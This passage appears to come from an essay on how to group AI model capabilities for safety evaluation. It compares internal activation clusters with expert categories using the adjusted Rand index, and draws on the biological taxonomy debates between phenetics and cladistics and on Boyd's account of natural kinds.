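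Outsiders usually can't get activations from a closed model, but they could find clusters in open models and treat them as predictions about the closed one. If code repair and laboratory troubleshooting belong together, versions of the closed model that improved at one should also have improved at the other, and by more than at unrelated tasks. Usama and Chang's results are a reason to run this test. Alternatively, the developer could run the stability checks and publish the share of groups that recurred. An outside evaluator should choose the seeds and dictionary sizes beforehand, so that the developer can't pick a convenient run.

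## Measuring how far internal clusters depart from expert categories

Once a cluster reappears with new seeds and dictionary sizes, an evaluator can compare it with an expert's categories. Two groupings of a few dozen tasks will almost always differ somewhere, so the evaluator needs to know whether they differ as much as two unrelated groupings would, and whether the difference comes from the model or from how the groupings were compared.

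### The adjusted Rand index

Researchers often measure agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which considers every possible pair of tasks. In an invented case, an expert puts four tasks under biology and four under cyber. Inside the model, two tasks from each subject fall in group X and the other two in group Y:

| | Group X: recalling technical facts | Group Y: finding and fixing faults over many steps |
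|---|---|---|
| Biology | Virology quiz; quiz on laboratory equipment | Troubleshooting a failed DNA copy; correcting a faulty procedure |
| Cyber | Quiz on network protocols; quiz on known software flaws | Repairing a crashing program; tracing a network fault |

Eight tasks make 28 pairs. The expert puts 12 of these pairs together, six in each subject, and the model's groups also contain 12. Four pairs are together in both groupings, one in each cell of the table, and eight are apart in both. The two groupings therefore agree on 12 of the 28 pairs, which gives a plain Rand index of 43%. This is below the 51% average for random groupings of the same sizes.

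The adjusted index corrects for chance:

adjusted Rand index = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that are together in both groupings. E is the number expected by chance, which is the product of the two groupings' pair counts divided by the total number of pairs, or 12 × 12 / 28 = 5.14. M is the average of the two pair counts, here 12, and S equals M only when the groupings are identical. The result is (4 − 5.14) / (12 − 5.14) = −0.17, slightly worse than chance.

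The groups in this example make sense, yet noise would often produce the same score. Of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks for group X, 36 split both subjects evenly and give −0.17, so a random grouping gets this score more than half the time. Another 32 put three tasks from one subject with one from the other and give 0.125, and only two reproduce the expert's categories. Adding tasks would not solve the problem, because with 80 tasks divided in the same proportions, the index would be −0.01 and most random groupings would also score close to zero. A score near zero is evidence that the expert's categories are a poor guide to the model's groups, but it doesn't show that the model's groups are real.

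Goudarzi and colleagues' score of 0.10 for mathematics needs similar care. They clustered solutions to five collections of problems separately, and one collection, GSM8K, has only one topic label. With a single label, S always equals E, so the index is zero whatever the model does. If 0.10 is a plain average over the collections, leaving out GSM8K would raise it to 0.125. The comparison with clusters based on wording, which scored 0.38, is still fair because GSM8K contributes a zero to that score too.

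The match between clusters and topics also varied widely across collections. Goudarzi and colleagues called a cluster topic-pure if more than 70% of its solutions had the same topic. In a collection of computer-generated problems, where the topic largely determines the method, 28 of 54 clusters were topic-pure. In the two collections of competition problems, only 1 of 86 was. The central examples of one cluster came from precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory, and all of them turned the problem into equations and eliminated variables. Clusters from the same models can therefore seem to match expert categories or not, depending on whether tasks in a category call for the same method.

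### Skills and modules in Llama

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) compared a model's internal organisation with a psychologist's list of abilities in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*. They took 53 skills from the research literature and sorted them into four cognitive functions: memory (including attention and processing speed), executive function, language and social cognition. They also collected 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and had GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, choose the skills each question required, for up to 100 questions per set.

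The next step was to find out which parts of a model each set of questions relied on. Bhandari and colleagues used three related models of about 7 billion parameters: Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna. They divided each model into modules, which are the separate tables of parameters within each layer. For each set of questions, they pruned the model, removing the parameters that seemed to matter least for those questions, and calculated

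importance of a module = (1 − change in accuracy) × share of the module's parameters that survived

where the change in accuracy counts as positive in either direction. To link a skill to a module, they multiplied the module's importance for each set of questions by the number of questions in the set that needed the skill, then added up the results. Two skills were close together in the resulting network if they had strong links to the same modules.

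A standard algorithm then divided the network of skills into communities, or groups of strongly linked skills. These communities did not match the four cognitive functions. The adjusted Rand index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08 in all three models, however heavily the models were pruned. Bhandari and colleagues also grouped the modules, linking two modules if they served the same skills. Each community of modules had a distinct mix of skills (p < 0.05). The models therefore seemed to have some internal specialisation that did not follow the psychologists' categories.

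Bhandari and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further. They matched each set of questions to the community of modules with the most similar mix of skills, and trained only those modules. For comparison, they also trained an equal number of randomly chosen modules, and all the modules together. Training all the modules gave the highest accuracy. Training the matched modules changed the parameters most, but gave no clear gain in accuracy over training random ones.

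If each community stored particular skills, training the matching one should have helped more. But the comparison was weak, because the "random" modules were of the same type as the matching ones and only one or two layers away, where they may do similar work. The validation sets also had only 100 questions, too few to detect a difference of a few percentage points. The experiment therefore gives no support for treating the communities as separate stores of skill, though a weaker form of specialisation could have gone undetected.

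The near-zero index is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the labels may account for much of it. The list of skills includes echoic memory (brief memory of a sound) and auditory processing speed, although the questions were text. It also treats "mental flexibility" and "cognitive flexibility" as two skills. GPT-3.5 had to decide which of these skills a question needed, which a psychologist might have struggled to do consistently.

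The network's design adds to the problem because it connects skills to modules only through the sets of questions. If every set relied on much the same modules, a skill's links would depend almost entirely on how often GPT-3.5 had assigned it. Common skills such as reasoning would then have strong links to all the modules, and the communities would reflect how GPT-3.5 tends to assign labels.

The study is also limited by its three models, which date from 2023. Two are versions of Llama fine-tuned for conversation, so the three are hardly independent tests. Newer models that can work on software for hours may be organised differently. Repeating the study on a current open model, with better labels, would be more informative than analysing these results further.

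### Ablating one ability at a time

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, started from human abilities and used ablation to find which of them a benchmark relies on. Their ten abilities, adapted from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, include deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning, recall of stored knowledge and recall of details from a passage. A language model wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability. Ten volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree tried to match a sample of the questions to the abilities. They chose the intended ability 92% of the time overall, but only 74% of the time for the one that was hardest to recognise.

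To locate an ability, Kim and colleagues estimated how much setting each parameter to zero would change the loss on questions that test it. The estimate is the size of the parameter multiplied by the size of its gradient. They ranked the parameters of the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and set the top 1.024% to zero. They left the attention layers alone because when they ablated those as well, the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77% to about 10% and its answers turned into repetitive strings of arithmetic.

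They then measured how much each benchmark suffered with the Ability Impact Score:

score = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − accuracy from guessing)

For example, suppose a model gets 85% on a test with four options per question, where guessing gets 25%, and ablation lowers the model's result to 79%. The score is (85 − 79)/(85 − 25) = 0.10, which means the model lost a tenth of its advantage over guessing. A negative score means the model did better without the ablated parameters.

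GSM8K is meant to test mathematics, but in Llama 3.1 8B, ablating knowledge recall had a larger effect on it (0.091) than ablating quantitative reasoning (0.060). So did ablating analogy, deduction, recall from a passage, or the understanding of relationships between people or things. This is plausible, since the problems are written as short stories and the arithmetic is easy. If so, a drop in a model's GSM8K score could reflect a problem with something other than arithmetic.

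But the gap between 0.091 and 0.060 is only about 2.4 percentage points of accuracy. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports elsewhere that ablating quantitative reasoning lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 74.2%, which gives a score of 0.040. All ten ablations also lowered GSM8K accuracy, with scores from 0.044 to 0.091, as one would expect if removing any influential 1% of these parameters did some general damage. An evaluator could check this by ablating an equally influential set of parameters chosen without reference to the ten abilities. Without that comparison, the order of the abilities is a reasonable hypothesis about GSM8K but not a firm result.

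The names of the abilities may also be misleading. Natural Questions Open, a test of factual knowledge, had its highest scores for spatial and temporal reasoning. The ablated parameters may have stored facts about places and dates, although trivia may also require such reasoning.

Like ADeLe, this method starts from a human list, so it cannot discover an ability that is not on the list. On MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, all ten abilities scored between 0.09 and 0.13. Kim and colleagues concluded that programming needs a broad range of skills. The same even pattern could appear if programming relied mainly on something missing from the list, such as a general mechanism for tracing faults, whose parameters overlapped slightly with those for each listed ability. The method can show that a benchmark's label is too simple, but an evaluator would need unsupervised clustering to look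 for categories that psychologists have not named.

### Ruling out other explanations

Low agreement between clusters and known categories also occurs outside language models. Network scientists use the connections between people, genes or websites to find communities, then compare these with known labels. Hric, Darst and Fortunato (2014), in *Community detection in networks*, tried popular methods on a collection of real networks and found that every method's communities matched the labels poorly.

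Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, list four possible reasons for a poor match between a network's labels and the communities an algorithm detects. The labels may have nothing to do with the network's structure, the labels and the communities may reflect different aspects of it, the network may have no communities, or the algorithm may have failed to find them. Only the second corresponds to an interesting divergence between a model and an expert. To establish such a divergence for capabilities, an evaluator has to rule out poor labels, confounded tasks, the wrong level of detail and an artefact of the method.

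#### Poor labels

Labels can be wrong for mundane reasons. Peel and colleagues point out that in a network of American college football teams often used to test community detection, the conference labels came from a different season than the network data. In a capability study, a second expert should label the tasks without seeing the first expert's answers. The adjusted Rand index between the two experts is then a standard for judging the model's clusters. If the experts score only 0.4 with each other, a score of 0.3 for the clusters would be respectable.

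An evaluator can also check whether the labels are related to the model's internals at all. Peel and colleagues measure how well a set of labels accounts for the connections in a network, then shuffle the labels many times and count how often the shuffled ones do at least as well. An evaluator could adapt this by checking whether tasks that share a label are more similar inside the model than tasks that share a shuffled label. The test uses the similarities directly, so its result doesn't depend on a clustering algorithm. However, it can detect even a weak relationship, so labels can pass without being the best description. Peel and colleagues found that several different sets of labels were related to the same connections in a law firm's networks of friendship, advice and shared work.

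#### Confounded tasks

In the invented example, every task in group X is a quiz and every task in group Y involves many steps. The model might just be separating short answers from long ones, with no special mechanism for finding faults. Hu and Ramachandran's cluster of multiple-choice tasks raised the same suspicion.

To check whether the clusters follow skill or format, the evaluator can vary the format independently of the skill. The evaluator could turn the virology quiz into a long interview and the failed DNA copy into a multiple-choice question about the most likely fault, and do the same for the cyber tasks. The new versions should stay with the old ones if the clusters follow skill, and swap clusters if they follow format. When rewriting is impractical, the evaluator can at least compute the index between the internal clusters and groups based on answer length, layout or wording.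 Goudarzi and colleagues checked this only indirectly. They found that clusters based on wording matched the topics much better than the internal clusters did, so the internal clusters are not just groups of similarly worded solutions.

#### The wrong level of detail

A model's clusters may be finer than an expert's categories without crossing the boundaries between them. Suppose the model divides the eight tasks into four pairs, two within biology and two within cyber. No pair mixes the two subjects, but the index is only 0.36 because the expert's groups are larger. Rai and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2, where their method divided examples of two tasks, completing a sequence and working out who received an object, into seven clusters. Every cluster contained examples of only one task. If the clusters within each task were equally large, the index would be about 0.29.

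A simple remedy is to report the share of pairs the model groups together that the expert also groups together. This share is 100% for the four pairs of tasks and 33% for groups X and Y. The evaluator should also repeat the comparison with different numbers of clusters. Goudarzi and colleagues let an algorithm choose any number of clusters from 5 to 12 for each model and collection. For one collection of competition problems, it chose the minimum of five for all eight models, so it might have chosen fewer if it could.

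Expert lists should also be tested at several lengths. *STaD* (2026), which looks for gaps in models' skills by breaking tasks into steps, tried lists of 5, 10, 20 and 40 skills. In the five-skill list, "duration arithmetic" covered several distinct subtasks of a time-calculation benchmark. In the 20-skill list, the skills corresponded to individual steps, such as finding where two intervals overlap. A cluster that seemed to cut across the skills in the shorter list might match the skills in the longer one.

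Some relationships between tasks run in only one direction, which a grouping can't represent. Rai and colleagues tested whether the circuit for one variant of a task, such as adding two numbers, also worked on another, such as adding three. In 43 of the 136 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant, and in 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did. A mechanism for a harder variant may include what an easier one needs, but not the reverse. The adjusted Rand index measures only whether tasks are grouped together or apart, so it can't capture this asymmetry. The direction could matter a great deal for safety testing, because training on advanced laboratory troubleshooting might improve basic troubleshooting even if training on the basics did little for advanced work.

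#### An artefact of the method

Clustering algorithms divide data into groups even when the data have no natural clusters. Goudarzi and colleagues compared their clusters with 200 random groupings of the same sizes and found that theirs were better separated in every case. This test is easy to pass, since k-means, the algorithm they used, forms compact groups and would beat random assignment on almost any data. A stricter test is to generate artificial data with the same overall spread but no clusters, run the same algorithm, and see whether the clusters from the real data are more distinct.

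The evaluator should also try a different method, because two reasonable methods can find different structure in the same data. The standard example is a karate club with 34 members that split into two factions after a dispute. Peel and colleagues show that one common statistical model of the members' friendships favours a division into leaders and followers, while a version that allows for some members having more friends than others favours one closer to the factions. Both divisions are real, so it would be a mistake to judge the methods by how well they recover the factions. A capability study that reported only one method could likewise find agreement or divergence depending on the method.

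Kang and colleagues used the main directions in a model's activations to choose training examples, and this improved mathematics scores more than choosing examples by human-defined skills. Some of the advantage may have come from the small trials they first ran to identify the most promising direction. Still, their groups passed a test of usefulness that Bhandari and colleagues' communities of modules did not.

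An evaluator could run a similar test on the eight tasks by ablating the parts of the model that are most active when it repairs a program. If group Y reflects a shared mechanism, this should reduce the model's performance more on troubleshooting the failed DNA copy than on the quiz about software flaws. If the expert's categories are the better guide, performance should drop more on the quiz. Ablating an equally influential set of other parts would show how much of either drop was due to general damage.

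## Choosing a principle of grouping: the dispute between phenetics and cladistics

Suppose ablation confirms that a model uses the same internal components to repair programs and to troubleshoot DNA copying. The evaluator then has two ways to group the tasks, one based on the model's internals and one on experts' categories, and good evidence that each reflects something real. More measurements of the same kind won't show which one to use. Biologists argued over a similar choice from the late 1950s to the 1980s. Some wanted to classify organisms by overall similarity, some by common descent, and some by the judgement of specialists, and these principles disagree about where some familiar animals belong.

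### The three schools

Phenetics, or classification by overall similarity, came largely from people who distrusted the specialists. Taxonomists in the 1950s learned mostly by imitating an expert on their group of organisms. In 1961 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson listed the steps in making a classification, but he expected "overlapping, jumping, and backtracking" among them. Sterner (2014), in *Well-Structured Biology*, traces phenetics to three groups of researchers who independently published similar ideas within 13 months.

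One of these researchers was Peter Sneath, who had sorted 38 strains of a bacterium into two broad groups and wondered whether they were separate species. Another was Robert Sokal, who bet over lunch that mathematics could classify organisms better than the traditional approach. A colleague, Charles Michener, gave Sokal data on 122 traits of 98 bee species, and the result slightly improved on Michener's own classification. They realised only a couple of years later that Sokal's method measured only resemblance and made no use of evolution.

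Sneath (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls being stuck on how much weight to give each trait until he concluded, on a London bus, that all traits should count equally. He reasoned that a trait seems important only when it occurs with many others. Feathers, for instance, seem important because animals that have them also have beaks and wings. A count of all the traits already includes the beaks and wings, so feathers need no extra weight.

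In 1963 Sokal and Sneath published *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy*, which offered one procedure for every kind of organism. The taxonomist measures many traits, codes them in a table, calculates the similarity of every pair of specimens, and has a computer cluster the specimens into a branching diagram. Each step may use only the output of the step before, so nobody can go back and change a trait's weight because the groups look odd. Sokal and Sneath regarded the measured traits as a statistical sample of a much larger number in the genome. If that was right, the classification should change less and less as more traits were measured.

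The German entomologist Willi Hennig proposed classifying organisms by descent in a 1950 book that appeared in English in 1966. Followers of this approach, called cladistics, want every group to be a clade, which is an ancestor and all its descendants. They find clades by looking for derived traits, which arose after the common ancestor of the organisms they are comparing. If two species share a derived trait, they probably inherited it from an ancestor that the other species don't have. A trait that all the species could have kept from the original ancestor is not evidence that any two of them are more closely related to each other than to the rest. Hennig checked proposed relationships against other evidence, such as where species live, and then used the relationships to reinterpret that evidence. He thought this worked in practice, although it looks circular.

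Ernst Mayr, an expert on birds, and Simpson both defended what became known as evolutionary taxonomy. Mayr thought a classification should reflect both the order in which lineages branched and how far each had changed since. This required judgement, because some traits are much better evidence of relationship than others. A trait that changes easily with diet or climate deserves little weight, and Mayr argued that specialists who knew the organisms could recognise such traits, whereas weighting all traits equally would ignore their knowledge.

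### A crocodile, a lizard and a bird

Imagine ten traits, each either present or absent, and suppose that the common ancestor of crocodiles, lizards and birds had none of them:

| Traits | Lizard | Crocodile | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | absent | absent | present |
| 6–7 | absent | present | present |
| 8 | present | absent | absent |
| 9–10 | absent | present | absent |

A pheneticist counts every match, including traits that both animals lack. A cladist counts only the derived traits that both have:

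| Pair | Matches | Shared derived traits |
|---|---|---|
| Crocodile and lizard | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Crocodile and bird | 3 of 10 | 2 |
| Lizard and bird | 2 of 10 | 0 |

The pheneticist therefore groups the crocodile with the lizard, and the cladist groups it with the bird. The crocodile and the lizard match on five traits because neither has gained them. The crocodile looks more like the lizard than the bird because birds have changed so much.

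Cladists can also compare the histories that each grouping requires. If crocodiles and birds are closest relatives, traits 6 and 7 each needed to arise only once, and explaining the whole table requires 10 changes. If crocodiles and lizards are closest relatives, crocodiles and birds must have gained both traits separately, which raises the total to 12. Cladists prefer the history with fewer changes, a principle they call parsimony.

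Mayr could have accepted the cladist's account of ancestry and still classed the crocodile with the lizard as a reptile, because the birds' five new traits would be a reason to give birds their own class. The traits in the table are invented, but biologists agree that crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards. Crocodiles and birds both have hearts with four chambers, for example, while lizards' hearts have three.

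### Arguments against overall similarity

The pheneticist's result depends on how the taxonomist counts traits. The birds' five traits, such as feathers and hollow bones, might all be adaptations for flight. If the taxonomist records them as a single trait, "built for flight", the table has only six traits. The crocodile now matches the lizard on one and the bird on three, so overall similarity groups it with the bird.

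The pheneticists' rule for such cases was to exclude a trait only if it was logically redundant. Having feathers doesn't logically imply having hollow bones, so both would count. But this rule is also a choice about weights, because it lets one change in a way of life count five times if it affected five parts of the body.

The taxonomist also has to choose a measure of similarity. Some standard measures ignore traits that both animals lack, on the grounds that a shared absence is weak evidence. By such a measure, the crocodile and the lizard share none of the five traits that at least one of them has, while the crocodile and the bird share two of nine. This again groups the crocodile with the bird, although every trait has the same weight as before.

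The choice of clustering algorithm can also change the groups. Suppose four species lie at 0, 2, 5 and 9 on a scale of difference, and an analyst wants two groups. An algorithm that joins groups by the distance between their nearest members puts the first three species together and leaves the last alone. One that uses the distance between their furthest members pairs the first two and the last two. A pheneticist can respond by trying several measures and algorithms and trusting only the groups that keep appearing, much as an evaluator repeats an analysis with new random seeds. That is sensible, but it would rule out the group of crocodile and lizard.

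The physicist Satosi Watanabe raised a more radical objection, the ugly duckling theorem. According to the theorem, if every possible property counts, any two different things share as many properties as any other two. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, reports a simple version by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which treats every possible group of things as a property. With only a crocodile, a lizard and a bird, there are seven groups: each animal alone, three pairs, and all three together. The crocodile and the lizard share two of these groups, their own pair and the group of all three. The crocodile and the bird also share two.

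Among any n things, every two share exactly 2^(n−2) groups, because a group that contains both may include or leave out each of the other n − 2. By this count, an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

Philosophers have tried to avoid this absurd conclusion in several ways. Some attribute it to the fact that anything has infinitely many properties, but the example of the three animals shows that the problem also arises in a finite world. Others deny that every description picks out a real property, so "is a crocodile or a bird" would not count as one. Blumson argues that many versions of this reply fail. David Armstrong's influential account, for example, implies that each thing has at most one property, so no two different things resemble each other at all. Blumson instead counts all the properties but gives more weight to the natural or important ones.

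The theorem shows that the score of five out of ten depends on someone's decision to measure these ten traits and not others. It doesn't make the score wrong, and pheneticists never counted every possible property. Maclaurin and Sterelny, in a book on biodiversity that Blumson quotes, therefore seem to go too far when they conclude that classification by overall similarity is "hopeless". Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, links the theorem to "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Someone who used such words would see different resemblances among the same emeralds.

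Convergence is a more practical problem. Unrelated lineages can evolve similar traits because they live in similar ways, as sharks and dolphins did when they became streamlined. Pheneticists could answer that a few misleading traits will hardly matter among hundreds, which is true if those traits are scattered at random, but not if one lineage has changed faster than the others. A hundred traits in the same proportions as in the table would still give the crocodile a 50% match with the lizard and 30% with the bird.

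Convergence can also mislead cladists. Mammals, for example, evolved four-chambered hearts separately from crocodiles and birds. If crocodiles and lizards had independently evolved three of the same traits, they would share three derived traits, while crocodiles and birds would share two. The history with the fewest evolutionary changes would then be wrong. Cladistics handles similarities kept from an old ancestor better than it handles convergence.

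In 1990 Charles Sibley, Jon Ahlquist and Burt Monroe published a large classification of birds based on the overall similarity of their DNA, so they didn't have to choose traits. It correctly grouped ducks and geese with chickens and their relatives. But comparing more of the genome did not prevent the mistake that the table illustrates. The classification put many songbirds into a group called Corvida because they looked close, having kept features of the ancestor of all songbirds. Later work showed that many of them were no more closely related to each other than to the remaining songbirds.

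### Arguments against descent

Strict cladists have to give up some useful groups. Any clade that includes crocodiles and lizards must also include birds, so the traditional reptiles, which exclude birds, are not a clade. Fish are not a clade either, because some fish are more closely related to humans than to other fish. Yet a zookeeper who learns that a new animal is a reptile in the traditional sense knows that it will probably need an external source of heat. Cladists can reply that the zookeeper can keep using the word, and that they object only to putting the group in a classification meant to show descent.

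Mayr objected that such a classification leaves out how much birds have changed. The philosopher David Hull argued that one hierarchy cannot clearly record both the order of branching and the amount of change. If Mayr's classification groups crocodiles with lizards, a reader can't tell whether lizards are the crocodiles' closest relatives or whether a closer relative was placed elsewhere because it had changed so much. Hull also criticised the pheneticists' hope for a classification free of theory, since deciding what counts as a single trait already takes some theory.

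Cladists also depend on a history that nobody observed. The table gives the ancestor's traits, but in practice a biologist has to infer them, usually by looking at a more distant relative. If frogs lack traits 6 and 7, the common ancestor of crocodiles, lizards and birds probably lacked them too. But this assumes that the frogs' lineage branched off earlier, which is also an inference. New evidence can change the tree, and with it the group names that people rely on.

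Some cladists, known as pattern cladists, responded by removing evolution from the method. Colin Patterson, Norman Platnick, Ronald Brady and others still grouped organisms by traits that define nested groups, but did not assume that a common ancestor explained the nesting. Platnick argued that a classification could test theories of evolution only if it did not presuppose them. Brady, in *On the Independence of Systematics*, found a precedent in Darwin, who took the hierarchy of groups from earlier biologists and used it as evidence for evolution. Darwin was entitled to do this only if people could recognise the hierarchy without the theory.

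That is a good argument about the order of evidence and explanation, but it leaves the pattern cladist with less reason to ignore resemblances that a pheneticist would count. Other cladists ignore them because shared ancestral traits don't show which lineages split most recently. The pattern cladist can say only that some traits mark off groups and others don't. Lacking feathers, for example, doesn't mark off a group, since lizards share that trait with oysters and oak trees. Few biologists are pattern cladists today.

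### What biologists settled and what they kept

The cladists won the argument over whether biologists can reconstruct evolutionary history. Haber (2008) reports general agreement that biologists can draw meaningful inferences about descent. Biologists still disagree about the best methods. People now often call any taxonomist who reconstructs descent a cladist, whatever their methods.

Phenetics survived where people need to tell organisms apart more than they need to know their history. Sneath went on to identify bacteria by computer, which by 1986 was becoming the norm in diagnostic instruments. A hospital laboratory can identify an unknown sample by comparing many equally weighted test results with those of known bacteria and finding the closest match. Botanists still use similarity to separate species that differ only slightly. Ecologists adopted many phenetic clustering techniques, and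 some biologists use a fast similarity-based method to approximate a family tree when better methods would take too much computing.

The pheneticists' division of labour also lasted. Sterner argues that Sokal and Sneath made it possible to build a career on studying classification methods by putting a table of traits between the biologist who knows the organisms and the algorithm that groups them. The pheneticists' opponents kept this arrangement but rejected the theory behind it. Specialists still use some of the judgement that Mayr defended, but they now use it before the calculation, when they decide what goes into the table.

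### Clusters of capabilities

Researchers who cluster tasks by a model's activations are close to the pheneticists. Hu and Ramachandran's data amount to a table with a row for each task and a column for each attention head, much like Sokal's table of bees and their traits. A problem like that of the birds' five traits can also arise with a model's features. A small dictionary of features might have one feature for biology, while a larger one has separate features for cells, viruses, plants, proteins and laboratory methods. An evaluator who gives every feature equal weight would count biology once with the first dictionary and up to five times with the second.

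Nearly every task involves some of the same activity, such as whatever a model uses to parse an English sentence. This shared activity can make two tasks look alike without showing a special connection, just as shared ancestral traits do for animals. Hu and Ramachandran reduced this problem by comparing each head's activity with its average over all the tasks. Their method is a little like the cladists' decision to ignore traits that every species inherited, though it doesn't refer to history.

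Methods that use learning history resemble cladistics more closely. POLCA, for example, groups predictions by when a model learned them, so it uses changes during training and not just the finished model. Models can also have real ancestors. Llama-Chat and Vicuna both began with Llama's parameters, so they may have inherited a skill that they share. If evaluators found that a base model could help someone make a pathogen, they would have good reason to test every model built from it, including those with extra training to refuse. But this kind of family tree can't serve as a capability taxonomy, because it groups models rather than their capabilities.

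Harm categories resemble Mayr's practice, because experts give some facts much more weight than others. In biology, OpenAI's experts care above all about whether a novice gets meaningful help. But Mayr weighted a trait by what it showed about how organisms are related, whereas OpenAI weights a capability by the harm it could lead to. Sneath had found that bacteriologists emphasised certain traits without saying why. OpenAI publishes criteria for its categories, so its reasons are at least open to criticism.

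The analogy with cladistics is the weakest of the three, because capabilities have no clear lineage. Laboratory troubleshooting did not descend from an earlier capability the way a lizard descends from its parents. Michaud and colleagues' results suggest that most predictions draw on several skills, so a diagram of how a model built new skills from old ones would have branches that join as well as divide. Developers can also train a model on another model's answers, which passes on a skill without copying any parameters. Bacteria exchange genes in a comparable way, which makes their family tree harder to draw too. Even when a model learns two skills at the same time, the cause may be only that examples of both appeared in the same stretch of training data.

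The best argument for cladistics is that species have one actual history of descent, so one tree is right even if nobody has found it yet. This argument doesn't carry over to capabilities, because nothing comparable makes one tree of capabilities the right one. An evaluator who groups capabilities by when a model learned them must give another reason for doing so, such as that the groups predict which skills will improve together.

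On the other hand, AI researchers can repeat a model's training under different conditions, whereas biologists can't rerun the evolution of crocodiles in a different climate. Chen and colleagues trained a small model repeatedly to test whether practising one skill helped it learn another. A developer could train one copy of a model on more code and another on the same amount of unrelated text, then compare their advice on failed laboratory procedures. If the first copy improved more, the developer would know that training on code can strengthen laboratory troubleshooting, even if the two tasks produced quite different activations.

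Blumson's solution requires some properties to count for more than others. Ablation experiments can help set these weights by showing which parts of a model matter most for a given result. The evaluator still has to choose which result to use, because parts that hardly matter for ordinary web text may be essential for work with pathogens.

### Dupré and the hospital's list

In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), the philosopher John Dupré argued that organisms belong to many real, overlapping groups, and that the right one to use depends on what someone wants to know or do. Biologists therefore did not have to find a single correct classification. One of his examples was the lily family, in which botanists of the time included onions and garlic. The family reflected real relationships between the plants, but it would be of little use to a cook choosing ingredients.

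Venomous animals are a clearer case for safety evaluation. They include some snakes, spiders, jellyfish and snails, and the platypus. The smallest clade that contains them all also contains humans and most other animals. They aren't a similarity cluster either, since a venomous snake looks and lives much more like a harmless snake than like a jellyfish. A hospital still needs a list of the venomous animals in its area, and neither Sokal's method nor Hennig's would produce one.

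A hospital's list of dangerous animals depends on the patient as well as the animal. The venom of the Sydney funnel-web spider is very dangerous to people but much less so to cats and dogs, so a vet has reason to keep a different list. Harm categories for AI likewise depend partly on who might use a model. The hospital may still find other classifications useful. An antivenom for one snake often works against its close relatives, so a doctor without an exact match has good reason to consult the snakes' family tree.

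Critics of Dupré's pluralism worry that if purposes decide how things are classified, any list that suits somebody could be legitimate. Dupré did require the members of a group to have something real in common, which rules out animals whose names begin with V, but many useless groups would still pass. A cladist could also accept the hospital's list without changing the tree of life, because the list isn't meant to show descent. Pluralism is therefore more persuasive as a limit on what cladistics is for than as an objection to it. It also gives little help when one document has to serve competing purposes, as when a company chooses the headings for its safety framework.

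## Testing whether a cluster is a kind: properties and the mechanisms that hold them together

Dupré's pluralism allows many groupings, including some that don't help predict anything. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a stricter standard for natural kinds, the groups that reflect how the world works and not just how people sort it. In Boyd's account, the members of such a group share a cluster of properties, and something causes those properties to occur together. An evaluator can apply this standard to a capability category, whether it came from an expert or from a model's activations.

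### Boyd's account

Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, starts from a problem with John Locke's view that nature makes things similar or different, but people sort them into kinds more or less as they like. If Locke were right, a chemist who had tested a hundred samples of a substance would have no reason to expect the next one to behave the same way, because the samples might share only the features that earned them the label. Yet chemists routinely make such predictions successfully. Boyd concludes that a category used for prediction or explanation has to fit the causes at work in the world, so people must discover its definition rather than simply stipulate it.

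Philosophers call a category projectible to the degree that what people learn about some members holds for others. Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, defines this for pairs of properties. Knowing that a stone is an emerald is a good reason to expect it to be green, but no reason to expect it to be oval. Categories differ in how many such inferences they support and how reliable those inferences are. Someone who knows that a sample is gold can infer its density, melting point and conductivity. Dirt may be sand, oil or soot, which have little in common except being unwanted where they are. "Cyber capability" is projectible to the extent that a model's results on some cyber tasks predict its results on others.

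Boyd calls many natural kinds homeostatic property clusters, meaning sets of properties that tend to occur together because of one or more causal processes. For example, animals of one species resemble each other in anatomy, physiology and behaviour, and interbreeding helps to keep them alike. No single property is essential, so a dog with three legs is still a dog. When one species splits into two, the intermediate populations don't clearly belong to either, so some questions about classification have no right answer. Boyd argues that a sharper definition would mislead by hiding the variation on which evolution depends.

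How closely a definition must match the world depends on what people use the category for. Biologists use "gene" to explain and predict, so its definition should contain little convention, whereas the definition of "fish fork" can be almost entirely conventional. Boyd gives legal marriage in New York State as an intermediate case. Its definition relies partly on consent, a psychological matter that the law can get wrong, and partly on fairly arbitrary rules about who counts as clergy. Harm categories also mix fact and convention. Whether a model's advice helps a novice grow a pathogen is a matter of fact, while the threshold of thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm is a convention.

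The philosopher Ian Hacking objected that people change in response to how others classify them, so kinds of people are not facts of nature. Boyd answers that this influence is causal like any other, and that a category can affect its members and still support predictions about them. In *On Boyd* (1991), Hacking called the theory of clusters "the best recent contribution to the doctrine of natural kinds" but still resisted extending it to people.

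The same kind of influence can affect AI capabilities. If a developer buys training data for everything that its safety framework lists under "cyber", those skills may improve together because of the label. The mechanism would then be the company's training plan, not anything inside the model. Boyd's account allows for this, since almost any causal process can count as a mechanism. The cluster would be real, but the skills might stop improving together as soon as the company changed its plan.

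### Objections to the mechanism

Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that human conventions help to decide which mechanism defines a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. Memory is an example. *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* describes the patient H. M., whose surgeons removed the hippocampus from both sides of his brain to relieve life-threatening seizures. He could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events, but he could still read and write. Neuroscientists now treat memory for facts and events as a different kind from memory for skills. Yet both depend on changes in the connections between nerve cells, so a scientist interested in that mechanism could reasonably classify them as one kind.

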